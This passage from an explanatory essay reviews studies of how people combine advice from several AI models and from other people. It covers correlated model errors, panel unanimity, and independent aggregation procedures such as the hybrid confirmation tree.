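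Correlations between pairs of models also understate how often a whole group fails together. When Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, every model got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong, more than twice the share that the pairwise correlations predicted. The models may have given different wrong answers, though, rather than all agreeing on one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much unanimity is worth. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The inverse of the variance formula gives the number of independent advisers that would be equally useful:

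*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At this correlation, adding more models could never raise the number above about 2.6.

All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Unanimity was a useful sign, because the average model was right on only 68% of all items. But someone who treated the nine models as independent judges would expect one error in 10,000 unanimous answers, and the actual rate was about one in 11. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the error rate would probably be lower on clearer questions.

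A majority vote may also be less accurate than the best model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. But users don't always know which model is best for their question, and a vote can be more accurate than a model picked at random. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right on 72.0% of items, about the same as the best model and four percentage points above the average model.

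### Panels of one, three and five AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested what people do when several AIs advise them. Their two experiments had 348 participants, 260 of them in the first. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind from short profiles. Some predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s, some whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, and some whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. For each prediction, they gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs in turn, and gave a final answer. They learned the right answers only in three practice rounds.

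The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of questions about the profile. The researchers trained all the trees on the same 500 cases and kept only those that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 test cases, or 70%. GPT-4o then turned the factors behind each prediction into a short written explanation, but it made none of the predictions, so the mistakes came from the trees.

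Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time on average. In the income task, their final accuracy was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three. In the dating task, median final accuracy was about 64% with one AI and 68% with three. Both differences were statistically significant. Participants did not do significantly better with five AIs than with one in either task, though the difference in the dating task was close to significant (p = 0.064). In the recidivism task, the number of AIs made no significant difference.

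Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a few advisers help, but adding more brings no further benefit. Their evidence for the first claim is stronger. With only about 30 people for each task and panel size, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference between three AIs and five.

The trees' errors were also correlated, which limits what extra advisers could add. All three trees on a panel agreed in an estimated 67% of income cases, 62% of recidivism cases and about 54% of dating cases. These estimates are based on how often participants agreed with the panel overall, when it was unanimous and when it was split. Three independent advisers, each 70% accurate, would have been unanimous in 37% of cases. These figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 between two trees' errors, close to what Chen and Kohli found for language models, so the trees were a reasonable substitute for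 them in this respect.

### Unanimity, one dissenter and a close split

The level of agreement within a panel had a much larger effect than its size. The table shows how often people who had disagreed with the panel's majority switched to its answer:

| Panel's answers | Income | Recidivism | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three AIs, 3–0 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three AIs, 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five AIs, 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
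| Five AIs, 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five AIs, 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

People were right to follow larger majorities more often. But in all three tasks they followed a 4–1 majority less often than a 3–0 one, although both would be equally strong evidence if the advisers were independent. They may have reacted to the disagreement as well as the margin. Tsuchiya and Baba did not test this comparison, and different people saw the panels of three and five.

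In panels of five, a single dissenter significantly reduced switching in the recidivism and dating tasks but not in the income task. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views because dissent weakens the pressure to conform. Their accuracy results give only mixed support for this recommendation. When people had first disagreed with the majority on a recidivism case, their final answers were right 67% of the time after a unanimous panel and 37% after a panel with one dissenter. The corresponding figures were 62% and 49% for dating, and 56% and 75% for income, but neither difference was significant.

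When the panel split 3–2, the advice made participants no more accurate. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion from too many conflicting opinions. Keeping one's own answer is also fairly sensible here. If a person who is right 64% of the time disagrees with a 3–2 majority of independent advisers, the majority is right only 57% of the time, so ignoring it reduces accuracy only slightly. But people did become more accurate after 2–1 splits, which should be equally informative, so the number of opinions may have been part of the problem.

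Unanimity made people accept more advice without clearly improving their discrimination. The next table covers panels of three, again for cases in which the person had first disagreed with the majority:

| Task and panel | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income, 3–0 | 90% | 79% |
| Income, 2–1 | 46% | 40% |
| Recidivism, 3–0 | 54% | 58% |
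| Recidivism, 2–1 | 31% | 25% |
| Dating, 3–0 | 59% | 68% |
| Dating, 2–1 | 37% | 35% |

Each participant saw only a few unanimous errors, so these rates are imprecise. Still, participants showed little ability to recognise when a unanimous panel was wrong, even with explanations to read. They benefited from trusting unanimous panels more than divided ones mainly because unanimous panels were right more often.

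Participants' confidence, measured on a scale from 0 to 6, also rose by about 0.4 to 0.5 points after three AIs agreed and fell by about 0.2 after they split 2–1. In the income and recidivism tasks, it fell after 3–2 splits as well. Some of the rise was justified because unanimous panels were more accurate, but without feedback, participants couldn't learn how much.

People may go along with a majority because they think the others know better or because they want to avoid standing out. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, people gave an obviously wrong answer in 37% of trials when everyone before them had done so. Tsuchiya and Baba think that both reasons played a part in their study, but the evidence for social pressure is weak. When they asked participants whether the AI had put pressure on them, average answers ranged from 1.1 to 1.6 out of 6. Of 18 correlations between people's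 impressions of the AIs and their tendency to switch, three were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. In the second experiment, 88 new participants saw advisers with human faces, names and a conversational tone, but this changed neither their accuracy nor how often they followed the advice.

### Letting people and AI answer separately

A judge who sees other people's answers may adopt their mistakes, and the judge's answer is then no longer independent evidence. Berger and colleagues tested a form of independent aggregation that avoids this, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI answer the question without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person answers and settles it.

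Suppose people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time and all errors are independent. The person and the AI are both right in 56% of cases and disagree in 38%. The second person is right in 70% of the disagreements, so

accuracy = 0.56 + 0.38 × 0.70 = 82.6%

This is better than either the person or the AI alone, and it takes an average of 1.38 people per decision. A majority vote of three people, with the third voting only if the first two disagree, would be right 78.4% of the time and take an average of 2.42 people.

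Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure by combining answers that people had given without AI help, then compared its accuracy with that of people who had received AI advice. Independent aggregation was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points overall. The gain ranged from 0.2 points for judging whether beer reviews were positive to 6.6 points for spotting fake hotel reviews. In four datasets, the difference was small or uncertain enough that it could be zero.

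Independent aggregation was 10 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, a way to separate how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes, to explain the difference. They calculate two numbers from *h* and *f*, the shares of right and wrong advice that people follow when they disagree with the AI:

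*d′* = z(*h*) − z(*f*)

*c* = −½[z(*h*) + z(*f*)]

The function z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. A *d′* of 0 means people follow right and wrong advice equally often. A positive *c* means they tend to reject advice, and a negative *c* means they tend to accept it. In 37 of 41 comparisons, the model correctly predicted which procedure would be more accurate.

Berger and colleagues conclude that people who receive advice do not distinguish right advice from wrong well enough and accept too little of it. Based on their overall figures, accepting too little seems to explain most of the difference between the procedures. People with advice followed 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, which gives a *d′* of 0.43 and a *c* of 0.63. The second person in the other procedure never saw the AI's answer but sided with it in 71% of disagreements when it was right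 and 53% when it was wrong. Treated as acceptance rates, these give a *d′* of 0.48 and a *c* of −0.31. The second person was therefore only slightly better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but sided with the AI far more often.

On those figures, the second person settled about 62% of the disagreements correctly, and siding with the AI every time would have done about as well. These are averages, though, and in some datasets independent aggregation did beat the AI alone.

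### Why the second person helps less than the formula suggests

In the example with independent errors, the second person was as accurate on disputed questions as on the rest. In Berger and colleagues' data, the rates of agreement imply that people working alone were right about 69% of the time overall, compared with 62% for the second person on disputed cases. The difference may arise because disputed cases are often harder and people tend to share misconceptions.

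*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) models this overlap by assuming that the second person repeats the first person's answer with a certain probability and otherwise answers independently. If that probability is 0.3 in the example above, accuracy falls from 82.6% to 78.8%, slightly below the AI's own 80%. The procedure was also less accurate than the AI alone in each of six real datasets, which covered skin cancer, deepfakes, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts, but it beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

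A moderately accurate person may still be a more useful second opinion than another, more accurate AI, which may mostly repeat the information the first one gave. In the ten datasets, people were right in about 73% of the cases the AI got right and 57% of those it got wrong. That corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.15 between human and AI errors, compared with about 0.4 between the errors of different language models. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the 0.15 estimate pools very different datasets.

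Accuracy depends heavily on who the second person is. In five datasets, Berger and colleagues could divide people into low, middle and high performers. When a high performer settled the disagreements, accuracy was 17 points higher than with ordinary advice on low performers' cases and 5.6 points higher on high performers' cases. When a low performer settled them, accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower than with ordinary advice. Organizations could therefore give senior staff only the disputed cases, which made up between a fifth and a half of the total.

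The comparison also measures more than the effect of independence, because only independent aggregation uses a second person. A fairer test would give independent aggregation and ordinary advice the same amount of human time, perhaps by letting a second person review cases in which the first person rejected the AI's advice. The simulated second person didn't know that anyone had disagreed, whereas real people who know they are settling a dispute might take more care or try to guess the AI's answer.

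### When ordinary advice does better

The two procedures differ only when the person and the AI disagree, assuming that nobody abandons an answer the AI supports. Ordinary advice is therefore better when people who hear the AI's objection end up right more often than a second person answering from scratch. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, people would have to settle more than 70% of these disagreements correctly.

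Weak human judgment lowers this threshold. If people are close to guessing and the AI is good, the second person adds little, and accepting most advice works better. If people and the AI are both moderately accurate, a modest ability to tell good advice from bad is enough. If people are more accurate than the AI, they have to reject most of its objections and still recognise the few that are right, which is difficult.

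Berger and colleagues found examples of the first case among 16 conditions in which the AI also explained its answer or stated its accuracy. Independent aggregation was more accurate than ordinary advice in 11 of these, about equal in two, and less accurate in three, all involving fake hotel reviews. People could identify these reviews only 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Ordinary advice had its largest advantage, 6.0 points, when people saw how accurate the AI was. It had been 6.7 points worse than independent aggregation when they saw neither the AI's accuracy nor an explanation, so showing people the AI's accuracy seems to have made them about 13 points more accurate.

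### Judging before or after the advice

Independent aggregation needs a second person, but an organisation could more easily ask people to record their own answer before they see the AI's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, with 150 people who read witness statements and judged how likely defendants were to be guilty. Some judged each case before seeing an AI's assessment, and could then confirm or change their answer. Others saw the AI's assessment first. The AI was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

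In the third case, where the AI's assessment was wrong, 66.2% of the people who had not yet seen it judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. This gap shows how much harm the wrong advice did. It doesn't show that judging first prevents the harm, because the first group had not yet received the advice. After that group saw it, only 43.2% of them answered correctly, compared with 34.2% of the people who had seen the AI's assessment first, a difference that could be due to chance.

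The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three of them. After seeing the AI's assessments, 31.3% of the participants who had first judged the cases themselves were right in all three, compared with 29.5% of the others. Few people in either experiment fully adopted the AI's wrong verdict. Many seem to have moved to "medium probability of guilt", which counted as wrong.

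Other experiments suggest that it can matter whether people answer before or after seeing the advice. According to Agudo and colleagues, Green and Chen (2019) found that people predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they made their own estimate before seeing an algorithm's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people followed an AI's wrong answers about food less often if they had answered first. Recording an answer may make people think harder, but it doesn't stop them from giving up a right answer, as many of Jones and colleagues' students did.

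Under independent aggregation, the person who answers first can't revise their answer, so the AI's persuasiveness, confidence, flattery and fluency don't affect the result. An AI that never hears the person's guess also can't copy it. But the person loses anything useful the AI could have told them. In Cohen and colleagues' study, for example, participants solved many more logic questions when they could read the AI's explanation.

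### Gains from traits and gains from procedure

The example with 70% accurate people and an 80% accurate AI makes it possible to compare the two kinds of improvement. The table assumes independent errors and uses rates of acceptance from experiments described earlier:

| How people use the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 70% |
| Advice, followed as in Berger and colleagues' datasets (34% of right advice, 20% of wrong) | 75% |
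| Advice, followed as with Jones and colleagues' LLM (78% and 63%) | 80% |
| Advice, followed as with Jones and colleagues' human advisers (65% and 33%) | 81% |
| Always accepting the AI's answer | 80% |
| Independent aggregation | 83% |
| Advice, with perfect discrimination | 94% |

A trait that only makes an AI more persuasive can raise accuracy to 80% at most, because people reach that by accepting everything. To go beyond this, people have to tell the AI's right objections from its wrong ones. Doing this perfectly would raise accuracy far more than independent aggregation would, but doing it at the rates measured in these experiments would raise accuracy less than independent aggregation.

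Which change helps more depends on why people misuse the advice. For fake hotel reviews, telling people the AI's accuracy helped about twice as much as replacing ordinary advice with independent aggregation, because people had been rejecting advice from an AI that was much more accurate than they were. For skin cancer, Berger and colleagues found that dermatologists were no more accurate with explanations than with plain advice, while independent aggregation was about 3 points more accurate.

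Combining independent judgments may help less if people use the same AI every day and begin to imitate it in their own first guesses, as Noti and Chen's participants did. Two colleagues who have learned from the same AI will agree with it, and with each other, more often than their separate knowledge justifies.
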